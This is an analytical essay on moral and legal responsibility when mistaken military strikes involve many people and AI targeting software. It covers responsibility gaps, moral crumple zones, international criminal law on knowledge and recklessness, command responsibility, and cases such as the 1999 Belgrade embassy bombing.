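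## Moral responsibility when many people and machines contribute

Exercises with planted errors could show how often reviewers miss a mistake, but they would not settle who is morally responsible when a missed mistake kills a family. Critics of modern targeting often say that responsibility disappears when many people and programs share the work. They may have any of four problems in mind.

### Four problems with similar symptoms

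The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which can arise without any machine. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision because many officials contribute to it in many ways. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone collectively, and proposed judging each official by what they caused and by whether they acted knowingly and freely.

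The responsibility gap, by contrast, concerns machines that learn. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with the ordinary rule for machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. This assumes that somebody can predict what the machine will do, and a machine that changes its own rules during use breaks that assumption. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to traffic in a tower block and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that particular failure. Another example is software that diagnoses cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Matthias considers having an expert check every result, but argues that nobody would need the software if there were enough experts to do so. Armies that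 adopt targeting software because they are short of analysts face the same difficulty.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers could not predict its choice and the commander did not control it, so in Sparrow's view neither can fairly be held responsible for the attack. He thought the machine could not be held responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He saw a version of the problem even where a person makes the final decision, as when a fighter pilot relies on software that labels other aircraft as friend or foe.

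In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technological system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the headlines gave little attention to the designers of the confusing control room, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble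 with a clogged pipe.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2006) used the term "moral buffer" for an interface or automated recommendation that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. For example, doctors who use software to predict whether further treatment is futile may come to feel that the computer decided to end life support. Cummings also criticised a military mission-planning program for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature.

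| Problem | What goes wrong | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that it is hard to tell who answers for what | Who is responsible |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody could control or predict the machine's behaviour | Whether anyone is responsible |
| Moral crumple zone | Blame falls on the nearest operator | Whether the blame is fair |
| Moral buffer | The interface distances the user from the harm | Whether the user feels responsible |

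More than one of these can affect the same person. A drone operator might feel too little responsibility before a strike and receive too much of the blame afterwards.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Many hands and the responsibility gap both feed a sceptical argument about divided targeting:

1. A person is morally responsible for a wrongful death only if they had enough control over it and enough foresight of it.
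2. In a finely divided process, nobody has both.
3. Therefore, when such a process wrongfully kills someone, nobody is morally responsible.

The sceptic's argument works only if a single meaning of "enough" control makes both premises true. If enough control means the power to bring about the death alone, the second premise is true of most strikes, but the first is false, because a getaway driver who could not have robbed the bank alone is still partly responsible for the robbery. If it means the power to prevent the death by doing one's own job properly, the first premise is plausible, but the second is often false.

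Thompson (2017) argued in *Designing Responsibility* that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake. It is enough that the executive should have known such mistakes were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

### A chain of four people

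Suppose a missile destroys a house and kills a family of six. Four people handled the target file, which still described the house as a weapons store two years after it had stopped being one.

The data clerk copied the property record into the targeting database and left out its date, although the instructions required one. Software combined the undated record with recent van visits and recommended the house to an analyst as a target. She noticed children's bicycles in the latest image but did not mention them, because she was behind on her target quota. The validator was supposed to compare each file with an independent source but checked only that the form was complete. The commander read a summary and approved the strike. He had set the quota, and a month earlier his staff had told him that two other validated "stores" had turned out to be homes.

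| Person | What they could have done | What they could foresee | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data clerk | Entered the date | Very little, unless someone had explained what the database was for | A careless entry |
| Analyst | Reported the bicycles | That a family might live there | Withholding evidence of civilians, and a large part in the deaths |
| Validator | Stopped the file | That some files contain serious errors | Skipping the check that the post exists to provide, and a part in the deaths |
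| Commander | Refused the strike, cut the quota or ordered new checks | That validation was failing | Approving the strike, and keeping a process he had reason to distrust |

None of the four controlled the whole process, but the analyst, the validator and the commander could each have prevented the deaths, and each had reason to see the danger. The second premise is therefore false in this case. The clerk is the sceptic's best example, because the clerk had some control but hardly any foresight.

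The example also supports Thompson's advice to describe outcomes precisely. Asked who killed the family, the four people can each blame the others. It is much easier to establish who left out the date, who ignored the bicycles and who set the quota.

A second version of the case is harder. The clerk enters the date, but the link between the two databases drops it. The image shows no bicycles. The validator consults an independent source, which is also out of date, and the commander has no warning of trouble. All four do their jobs properly, and the family still dies. Replies to the sceptic have to work for this version as well.

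### Shares, offices, designers and organisations

One reply is that people can share responsibility without diluting it. If two people push an occupied car off a cliff and the occupant dies, each is fully responsible for the death, though one may deserve more blame if, say, the other acted under threat. If responsibility were a fixed quantity, four equal contributors would have 25 percent each, and adding 96 more would reduce each share to 1 percent, so a commander could become less guilty by adding staff.

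People who share responsibility also cannot excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would have done the same. Suppose two validators sign a file and either signature would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. Thompson pointed out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and nobody is responsible. He adopted an amended test, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient act. Both signatures count as causes under this test, because each would have been needed without the other.

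These points apply to people who did something wrong, so they settle the first version of the case but not the second. Thompson acknowledged a similar limit: even after investigators have found every individual fault, the harm may be far greater than the faults combined.

Another reply attaches responsibility to an office. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argued against Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, went further and proposed "blank check" responsibility. Under this arrangement, a person of high standing agrees in advance, as a condition of holding a prestigious office, to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do, even without any other causal link to the result. This rejects the sceptic's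 first premise by basing responsibility on consent instead of control.

Champagne and Tonkens recognised that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, and relied on informed consent to make it fair. Consent can create a duty to explain, resign or pay compensation, but it is less clear that it can make someone guilty. If a minister resigns over the second version of the case, the family's relatives have someone to address, but the minister has done nothing worse than before. Thompson also warned of officials who "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences, and an advance promise could make doing so easier.

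Looking at whoever designed the process works better in the second version. Someone connected the databases without carrying over the dates, and someone may have accepted the link without testing it. Thompson held that people who have the knowledge and power to correct a flawed process, and fail to do so, may be responsible even for large-scale harm. He also saw that design can itself be a problem of many hands, because organisations grow through many decisions over many years and some of the designers will have left. His solution was to appoint overseers with a specific duty to find and correct structural faults. This makes it clear whom to blame for future failures, but it does not make anyone responsible for a strike that has already happened.

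Finally, the organisation itself can bear responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation is a moral agent, but Thompson thought the answer mattered little, because governments can fine an organisation or condemn its conduct either way. An army can compensate the family and repair the database even when no individual is at fault. Thompson objected to blaming only the organisation. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame in its 567-page report. One of its co-chairs later said a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thought avoiding individual judgements made the report a worse guide for future officials.

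### When nobody could have predicted the error

Sparrow's argument would still hold if a machine's independence breaks the link between the people who deploy it and the harm it does. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) denied that it does. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be held responsible for them. Simpson and Müller replied that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a dangerous task to a nearly competent person is negligent, and so is giving one to a nearly competent machine.

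They did accept a narrower gap, which concerns blame. An engineer must build a bridge to a required standard, an official must inspect it and drivers must observe its weight limit. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to strengthen it against such a flood could have done more good elsewhere.

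It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred with targeting software. Suppose an army requires that no more than one recommendation in 100 names the wrong building. The software meets this standard if 20 of 2,000 recommendations are wrong, but not if 60 are. Someone examining one ruined house could not tell whether the software had met the standard. The people who chose the standard still have to justify it. They also knew roughly how many errors to expect, as did the officers who reportedly approved the use of Lavender. That undermines the claim that nobody in such a process has foresight.

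Thomas Simpson later applied the argument to decision-support systems in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. The title refers to a 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be decisive. Military software may likewise recommend a plan that looks wrong to a commander but is better than anything the staff would have proposed. The commander can then judge only whether the system is generally reliable, which is mainly the job of those who tested and authorised it. Simpson concluded that a commander who uses the system as instructed is not to blame for the result, and that responsibility moves to the institutions that approve and regulate it.

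This fits a case in which the commander knows nothing that the testers did not. It fits the first version of the four-person chain badly, because the commander had heard about the two homes and so had evidence that the process was no longer performing as its approvers had assumed. The argument also needs a fair standard, which according to Simpson is that an autonomous weapon must pose less risk to noncombatants than an army without such weapons would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

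Two US Army instructors, Ringquist and J. David Thompson, take a stricter line in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They hold that commanders cannot delegate responsibility to a machine. They also worry that commanders who routinely defer to software will lose the practical judgement to know when it is wrong. Simpson's excuse would then become self-fulfilling, because the commander would have nothing to add. The officers who let that judgement decay would be responsible for that.

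Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests thinking of people who use opaque systems as "handlers", like those who work with dogs. A police officer cannot predict everything a dog will do, but is plainly responsible for releasing it in a crowded playground. Wood accepts that the analogy has limits. For example, a handler may spend years with a single dog, whereas an analyst may have used a program for only a few months before an update changes how it behaves.

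Part of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility gap" for several different failures. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent future harm). In the second version of the chain there may be a gap in culpability, because nobody deserves blame. The army can still explain the strike to the relatives, report it to parliament and make someone responsible for the database link.

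### How responsible people feel

How responsible people feel can differ from how responsible they are. The clerk in the first version might lie awake for years over a missing date, while the commander sleeps well because the file was marked "validated", but these reactions don't determine what either is responsible for. Feelings still matter, because people who don't feel that a decision is theirs have less reason to check it.

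The best-known experiments on this subject are Stanley Milgram's, from the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Cummings reports that 35 percent of participants refused to continue when the victim was out of sight, and 70 percent when the victim was visible. The 70 percent figure comes from a version in which participants had to press the victim's hand onto a shock plate, so it reflects touch as well as sight.

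Another of Milgram's variations is closer to a divided strike. The participant did only a subsidiary task in the memory test, while someone else operated the shock switch. In this version 37 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the standard version, where they gave the shocks themselves. The result suggests that people find it easier to take part in harm when another person performs the final act. But the experiment measured obedience and does not directly show how responsible participants felt. Critics have also questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real.

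In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues tried to measure the feeling more directly. They relied on the fact that people tend to perceive a shorter delay between an action and its result when they act voluntarily. Participants harmed another participant, either by choice or on orders, and then estimated the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. They judged the delay to be longer when following orders, which the researchers took as a sign of a reduced sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own act.

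In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar's team studied a chain of command in which participants delivered real, painful shocks themselves, ordered someone else to do so, or passed on another person's order. Activity in brain regions associated with empathy was lower in commanders and intermediaries than in those who delivered the shocks directly. It was about equally low in both roles, even though commanders had more authority. Commanders and intermediaries did not differ in their sense of agency either, whether a person or a robot carried out the order. The experiment used small payments and brief shocks in a laboratory, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown.

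Software may add to this. Cummings cites interviews with 29 computer science students. Even these experienced users tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. Outsiders may also hold machines responsible. In *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), people judged an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot deciding whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk a child's life. Most were willing to judge the AI morally, and they distributed blame differently for machines and humans.

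Cummings recommended involving as few people as possible in a decision, because individuals tend to make less effort in a group. This conflicts with the case for independent checks. A second validator may catch an error that the first one missed, but each may also make less effort because the other is there. Giving them different questions would keep the extra check and make it harder for either to assume that the other had done the work. For example, one could assess the age of the evidence while the other looks for signs of civilians.

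### Developers, integrators and suppliers

Software also affects which choices people notice. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that agency, the capacity to make choices and act, becomes distributed between people and machines when they work together. Ekelhof's distributed control concerned the many points at which people and technologies shape a strike, whereas Bode claims that the interaction changes how people choose. In the four-person chain, the analyst considered the house because the software had recommended it, and she saw it as a possible weapons store from the start.

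This account usefully explains why adding a person at the end of a process may achieve little, but it does not imply that the machine bears part of the moral responsibility. Bode notes that the software reflects the choices of the people who designed it and prepared its data. Distributed agency is therefore a reason to consider the responsibility of more people.

Developers are responsible for foreseeable faults in what they build. Cummings describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, believing that it was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. The display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work this out during combat. The software ran as intended, but the people who specified the display could have foreseen that a crew under attack would need that figure.

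Integrators work between developers and users, fitting a system into an organisation's existing databases, procedures and training. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that public debate neglects them because people tend to attribute failures to either design faults or user error. The paper is about the decision to go to war, but the point also applies to targeting. In the second version of the chain, the property database was accurate and the recommendation software worked as its developers intended, but the link between them introduced the error. An integrator who understood both would have known that analysts needed the date. If a manager had ordered the integrator to finish in a week without tests, the manager would share the responsibility.

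Responsibility is harder to judge for a supplier whose general-purpose model performs one step, such as translating messages or summarising target folders. The supplier may have built the model for millions of ordinary users and may never see the folders. Sparrow held that manufacturers who disclose a limitation pass responsibility for it to those who deploy the system anyway. This is reasonable if the warning is specific. An army warned that "accuracy falls sharply in this dialect" knows what to test, but a warning that "outputs may contain errors" gives it almost no guidance because it applies to everything.

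Disclosure also cannot cover what the supplier learns later. A company that does not know about a military use is responsible for little more than honest claims and reasonable testing. Once it knows that its model is translating intercepts for a targeting cell, it can foresee that a mistranslation might contribute to a death. It then has reason to test the model on that kind of message, report failures and stop supplying the service if the army ignores them. A reseller or platform between the supplier and the army does not remove this duty, although it may make it harder for the supplier to find out how the model is being used. Ringquist and Thompson make a similar point about the trolley problem, arguing that someone who designs a model to choose the trolley's track still bears responsibility for who dies.

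### The charge of laundering accountability

Some critics believe that organisations benefit from this confusion. They argue that AI launders accountability: officials choose a loose threshold or a high limit on civilian deaths, software turns that choice into a list of targets, and the list looks like a technical finding rather than the result of an official's decision.

Placing a person at the end of the process can help an institution avoid responsibility. Simpson imagines a defence system that must hit 1,000 targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to signal approval. The operator is formally in control but cannot assess a single target. Simpson observes that this arrangement could let a military hold an individual liable for a bad strike while avoiding responsibility itself, and he calls it exploitative. It would be a deliberate moral crumple zone. *Crisis Governance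 at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) warns that blame also tends to fall on the nearest operator, even if nobody intends it, when an organisation using drone swarms has not assigned responsibility to specific roles.

The best reply is that software can make responsibility easier to trace. An experienced analyst may be unable to explain why a house looked suspicious, and two analysts may apply different standards without knowing it. A threshold is a number that someone set, and the system can usually record when. If officials lower it from eight to seven, the additional names on the list result from a decision made by identifiable people. On this view, laundering also cannot change who is responsible, because the official who chose the threshold remains responsible for it even if nobody finds out.

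That is a good answer to the claim that AI destroys responsibility. It answers the charge of laundering only if the records exist and someone outside the chain of command can see them. The US military has said it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, which weakens this answer considerably. The records may be missing because of poor system design rather than any intention to hide something, but the relatives of the dead would be no better able to find out who set the threshold.

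## Legal responsibility when knowledge is divided

Relatives who cannot find out who set a threshold will also struggle in a criminal court, where a conviction depends on what a particular person knew. International humanitarian law governs how the parties to a conflict may fight, and international criminal law punishes individuals for some of the worst breaches. An attack can be unlawful even if nobody who took part committed a crime.

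### Who plans or decides

Humanitarian law mostly addresses states. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) identifies Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, as one of the few provisions that clearly refer to a human decision-maker. The article places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do "everything feasible" to verify the target.

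The drafters did not specify a rank. Some delegates feared the wording would overburden junior officers, but most wanted a single rule that also covered close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide alone. Switzerland at first accepted these duties only for commanders of battalions and larger units, but withdrew that reservation in 2005.

The treaty does not define planning, so it is unclear how far the duty extends within a large staff. On a natural reading, it covers anyone whose work shapes a particular attack, including the officer who proposes the target, the validator and the weapons specialist. The commander who approves the attack is the person who decides on it. The duty probably does not cover a clerk who updated a property database years before anyone considered an attack, or an engineer who trained the software. Article 57 also does not specify who must call off an attack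 when the target turns out not to be military. Britain reads this duty as binding only people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. That would often include the pilot, who may have had no part in choosing the target.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia, Ukraine and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Israel and Iran have also not joined. The treaty mainly covers wars between states, so it does not govern American strikes on armed groups in Somalia. Where it does not apply, states must still follow customary law, which arises from general practice that they accept as law. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, on military decision-support software, bases the duty to take all feasible precautions on customary rules. The United States also accepts such a duty, although it disputes parts of the ICRC's account of customary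 law.

### "Everything feasible" with a machine's output

States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that, under the resulting "Rendulic rule", a court judges people on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench may therefore have to recognise that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, even though a pilot overhead could not.

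The Rendulic rule protects people from being judged in hindsight, but does not excuse them for ignoring information they could easily get. The US military's law of war manual requires decisions to be made in good faith, based on the information available. According to the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, this implies a positive duty to consider relevant information. The ICRC thinks someone is unlikely to meet the legal standard if they rely solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target.

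What else the person must do depends on the time and sources available. If software labels a building as a warehouse and the attack is three days away, a planner can check the date of the record, request a new image and call a regional specialist. If the software locates a mortar that is firing on troops, the planner may only have time to compare its position with a second radar track. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". A score of 95 alone therefore cannot show that the planner did everything feasible.

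### The crimes and the guilty mind

Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in its own right at the International Criminal Court (ICC). Two crimes in the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, are the most relevant to a mistaken strike:

- **Attacking civilians:** intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Disproportionate attack:** intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. The statute includes this crime only for international wars.

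Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation, the factual chain of events, from attribution, the judgement about who should bear legal responsibility. Someone can help cause a death without having the mental state that makes it a crime.

| Mental state | Meaning | At the ICC | In customary law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The person means to attack civilians | Enough | Enough |
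| Knowledge | The person is aware that civilian harm will follow in the ordinary course of events | Enough for disproportionate attack if the harm is clearly excessive; disputed for attacking civilians | Generally enough |
| Recklessness | The person sees a serious risk and unreasonably takes it | Generally not enough | Sometimes enough |
| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Not enough for these crimes | Not enough |

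The same evidence might lead to a conviction in one court and an acquittal in another, because courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that "wilfully" attacking civilians could include doing so recklessly, but not negligently. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise, and ICC judges have generally excluded recklessness.

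### A warehouse that became a market

Suppose a records officer knows that the army has not reviewed its file on a warehouse for six years. A regional analyst knows that traders have since turned the building into a covered market, but has not heard of any plan to attack it. Software recommends the building as a target because recent truck movements match the old file. The commander, who knows neither fact, approves the strike, and a missile kills thirty shoppers.

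| Person | What they know | What they do | What is missing for the crime of attacking civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records officer | The file is six years old | Leaves it in use | Part in the decision to attack, and knowledge that the building is civilian |
| Analyst | The building is a market | Nothing | Any part in the attack, and knowledge of it |
| Commander | Neither fact | Approves the strike | Knowledge that the building is civilian |

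One person who had known and done all these things could be guilty, but criminal law does not combine one person's knowledge with another person's act. It punishes people for what they chose to do, and none of the three chose to attack a market. Combining their knowledge would mean convicting the commander because of what a stranger knew.

Some courts combine individuals' knowledge when the defendant is an organisation. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England, holding that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. The ICC can try only individuals, so it cannot convict an army on that basis.

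The charge of disproportionate attack fails for a similar reason. The commander expected few or no civilian deaths, and the ICC's definition of the crime requires the accused to have judged the expected harm clearly excessive. An estimate below a casualty cut-off would help the defence but would not decide the question.

The case would be different if the analyst phoned the commander to say that the building was a market with nothing military in it, and the commander attacked it anyway. The commander would then have both known the facts and made the decision. When an army shares information better, it therefore prevents some mistakes and makes the remaining ones harder to excuse, which gives a cynical commander a reason not to ask.

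### Ignoring known unreliability

Suppose the commander still does not know about the market, but the records officer has warned him that 30 of the last 100 warehouses his staff checked had become civilian buildings. He approves the strike without checking this one. He has seen a serious risk and accepted it, which might be reckless under the approach in the Galić case. At the ICC, knowing of a 30 percent risk would probably not count as awareness that the building was civilian.

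Courts may treat a commander more severely if he suspects the truth and tells his staff not to forward doubts. Many national legal systems equate such wilful blindness with knowledge. The Rome Statute has no express rule on it, but a prosecutor could use the instruction as evidence that the commander already knew.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, write that selecting targets from information known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than a genuine accident. Discussing the school in Minab, they ask whether military authorities "knew or should have known" of the danger. The argument is convincing as a criticism of an institution that ignored its own analysts. But in a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to show that the warnings had reached the accused. "Should have known" is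 also a negligence standard, which can help establish that an attack was unlawful but does not prove the intent or knowledge that the ICC crimes require.

Approval by rule raises a harder question about knowledge. Suppose a commander approves 200 strikes recommended by software that wrongly identifies a civilian building in 2 percent of cases. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one strike hits a civilian building by mistake is

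1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98 percent.

The commander is therefore almost certain that some strike will be wrong, yet each strike is 98 percent likely to be right. The crimes concern a particular attack, so being almost certain about the series probably does not count as knowing that any one strike will be wrong. Otherwise a general would be guilty at the start of any large campaign, since some weapons always go astray. This defence weakens as the error rate rises. If the software were wrong 60 percent of the time, the commander would have reason to expect each strike to hit a civilian building.

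### Joint commission and assistance

People can commit a crime jointly even if none of them carries out all of it. ICC judges have required a common plan, an essential contribution from each person and the necessary mental state in each of them. Robbers can divide the driving and the shooting, but each must share the criminal purpose. The staff in the market case shared a plan to attack military targets, which is lawful.

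Someone can also be guilty of assisting another person's crime. The Rome Statute requires that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas for UN tribunals such as the ICTY it has been enough that the helper knew the help would assist it. The records officer knew that the file was old but had no reason to think that anyone planned a crime, and so meets neither standard.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that involving more people can make it easier to find someone guilty, because at least one of them may have known enough. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer did. Heller suggests that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

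The programmer in the example would be hard to convict of aiding, because aiding normally requires somebody else to have committed the crime, and the officer lacked the guilty mind. The Rome Statute covers people who commit crimes through an innocent person, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the programmer controlled the crime and intended it. Knowing that the software confuses uniforms does not establish either. The case would be much stronger if the programmer concealed the fault because he wanted policemen to die.

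### Command responsibility

Command responsibility requires less knowledge, so it might seem to solve the problem. According to Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines*, it is enough that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. He must also have had effective control over them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. The ICRC calls this indirect responsibility, based on a failure to act.

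The commander's responsibility is indirect, so it requires a crime by a subordinate. In the market case, neither the records officer nor the analyst committed one, so there was no crime that the commander should have known about. He may have had every reason to suspect the database, but "should have known" refers to subordinates' crimes, and a faulty record is not a crime. The software cannot count as the subordinate either, because it is not a person and cannot commit a war crime.

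The doctrine would apply if a validator discovered the market, hid the evidence to meet a quota and had the target attacked anyway. The commander could then be liable for the validator's crime if he had heard that validators were hiding evidence of civilians and did nothing. He could also be liable if he learned of the crime only afterwards and took no steps to have the validator punished.

The ICRC treats this separately from direct liability for an omission, where a person's own failure to act allows a grave breach (one of the most serious war crimes). An analyst who sees the market on a strike list and stays silent so that it will burn might be directly liable, if the analyst had a legal duty to speak. National military law can also punish less serious failures. The US military code, for example, makes it an offence to neglect a duty, so an officer who skipped a required check could be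 convicted without proof of intent to harm civilians.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Knowledge was divided in much this way on 7 May 1999, when NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 15. NATO meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. A committee reporting to the ICTY prosecutor reviewed the strike in 2000.

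An intelligence officer had estimated the building's position from its street address, using a map technique too imprecise for air attack. None of the three maps used showed the embassy's correct location. Other staff then compared the target's coordinates with a database that contained the same mistaken entry, so their check could not reveal the error. Late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected that the target's location was wrong and tried to raise the concern, but it never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

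The committee concluded that the aircrew should bear no responsibility, because they had been given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them false information. It did not discuss charges against the intelligence officers. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six senior managers, none of whom faced a criminal case.

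The committee also considered recklessness in other strikes. After a bomb aimed at a railway bridge hit a passenger train, the crew attacked the bridge again and hit the train a second time. At least ten people died. The committee was divided over whether the second attack was reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate it. According to Amnesty International (2000), the prosecutor accepted the committee's recommendation not to investigate the campaign. The committee relied mainly on public documents and did not interview anyone who directed or carried out the bombing. NATO answered its questions about particular strikes only in general terms. The review is therefore better evidence of how prosecutors treat such cases than of what each person involved knew.

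### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that some machine errors will leave nobody criminally responsible. He denies that this is a reason to ban autonomous weapons:

1. An accountability gap counts against these weapons only if it is larger than the gap that exists when human soldiers fight.
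2. A person who uses a weapon to commit a crime intentionally, knowingly or (where the law allows) recklessly can already be punished.
3. The real gap therefore consists of errors that nobody foresaw.
4. Soldiers who make honest mistakes escape punishment too.

A soldier who attacks an ambulance, sincerely believing it to be an enemy tank, is not a war criminal, and neither is a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral after mistaking them for Taliban fighters. But Heller limits this excuse when machines are involved. Someone who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably, especially in a way that broke the law, can hardly claim ignorance the next time.

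Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, disputes both the comparison and the acceptance of the existing gap. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) argues that human and machine errors are linked in targeting with autonomous weapon systems (AWS). A programmer's assumption may produce a false label, which an analyst then accepts because the software presented it. It makes little sense to count that as either a human error or a machine error. Militaries also publish too little about human mistakes to provide a baseline for comparison.

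Bo agrees that honest mistakes already go unpunished, but attributes this partly to laws aimed at intended harm and to a lack of political will. In her view, calling a strike a mistake can hide failures of the whole system. She cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how each participant in a strike can blame the estimate, the intelligence or someone else's order. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on failures of supervision and on foreseeable risk. She also warns that courts may blame the nearest operator, as has happened after aviation accidents. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems.

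Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that whether machines do better is an empirical question, and that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show that it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He accepted that people will often work alongside software, but if its advice is accurate, the danger may be that they wrongly reject it. He did not address Bo's proposals on criminal responsibility.

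Heller makes the stronger argument about a ban. It is hard to reject a weapon that causes fewer wrongful deaths merely because nobody goes to prison for those it does cause. But his test depends on whether "larger" refers to a proportion or a total. Suppose people working alone carry out 100 strikes, 10 of them wrong, and someone is punishable for two of those. With software they carry out 400 strikes, 20 of them wrong, and someone is punishable for one. Unpunished errors fall from 8 percent of strikes to just under 5 percent, but their number rises from 8 to 19.

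Bo's argument is stronger for decision-support software than for a weapon that acts alone. A commander who approves the software's incorrect recommendation makes an honest mistake, which the law already excuses. Better test results for the software do not explain why the commander failed to check the recommendation.

### Precautions without a crime

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the duty of precaution rather than punishment. They challenge the assumption that decision-support systems are harmless because a person makes the formal decision. Citing Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that software is now involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They consider speed, system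 error and cognitive bias together, since each can make the others harder to correct.

An assessment of precautions under Article 57 therefore has to begin with decisions made before the final approval. If software chose the building, the assessment has to cover how the planners tested the software, whether they knew how old its data was and whether they left time to reject a recommendation. If a planner removed every independent source early on, a commander cannot make up for that by asking sensible questions before approving the strike.

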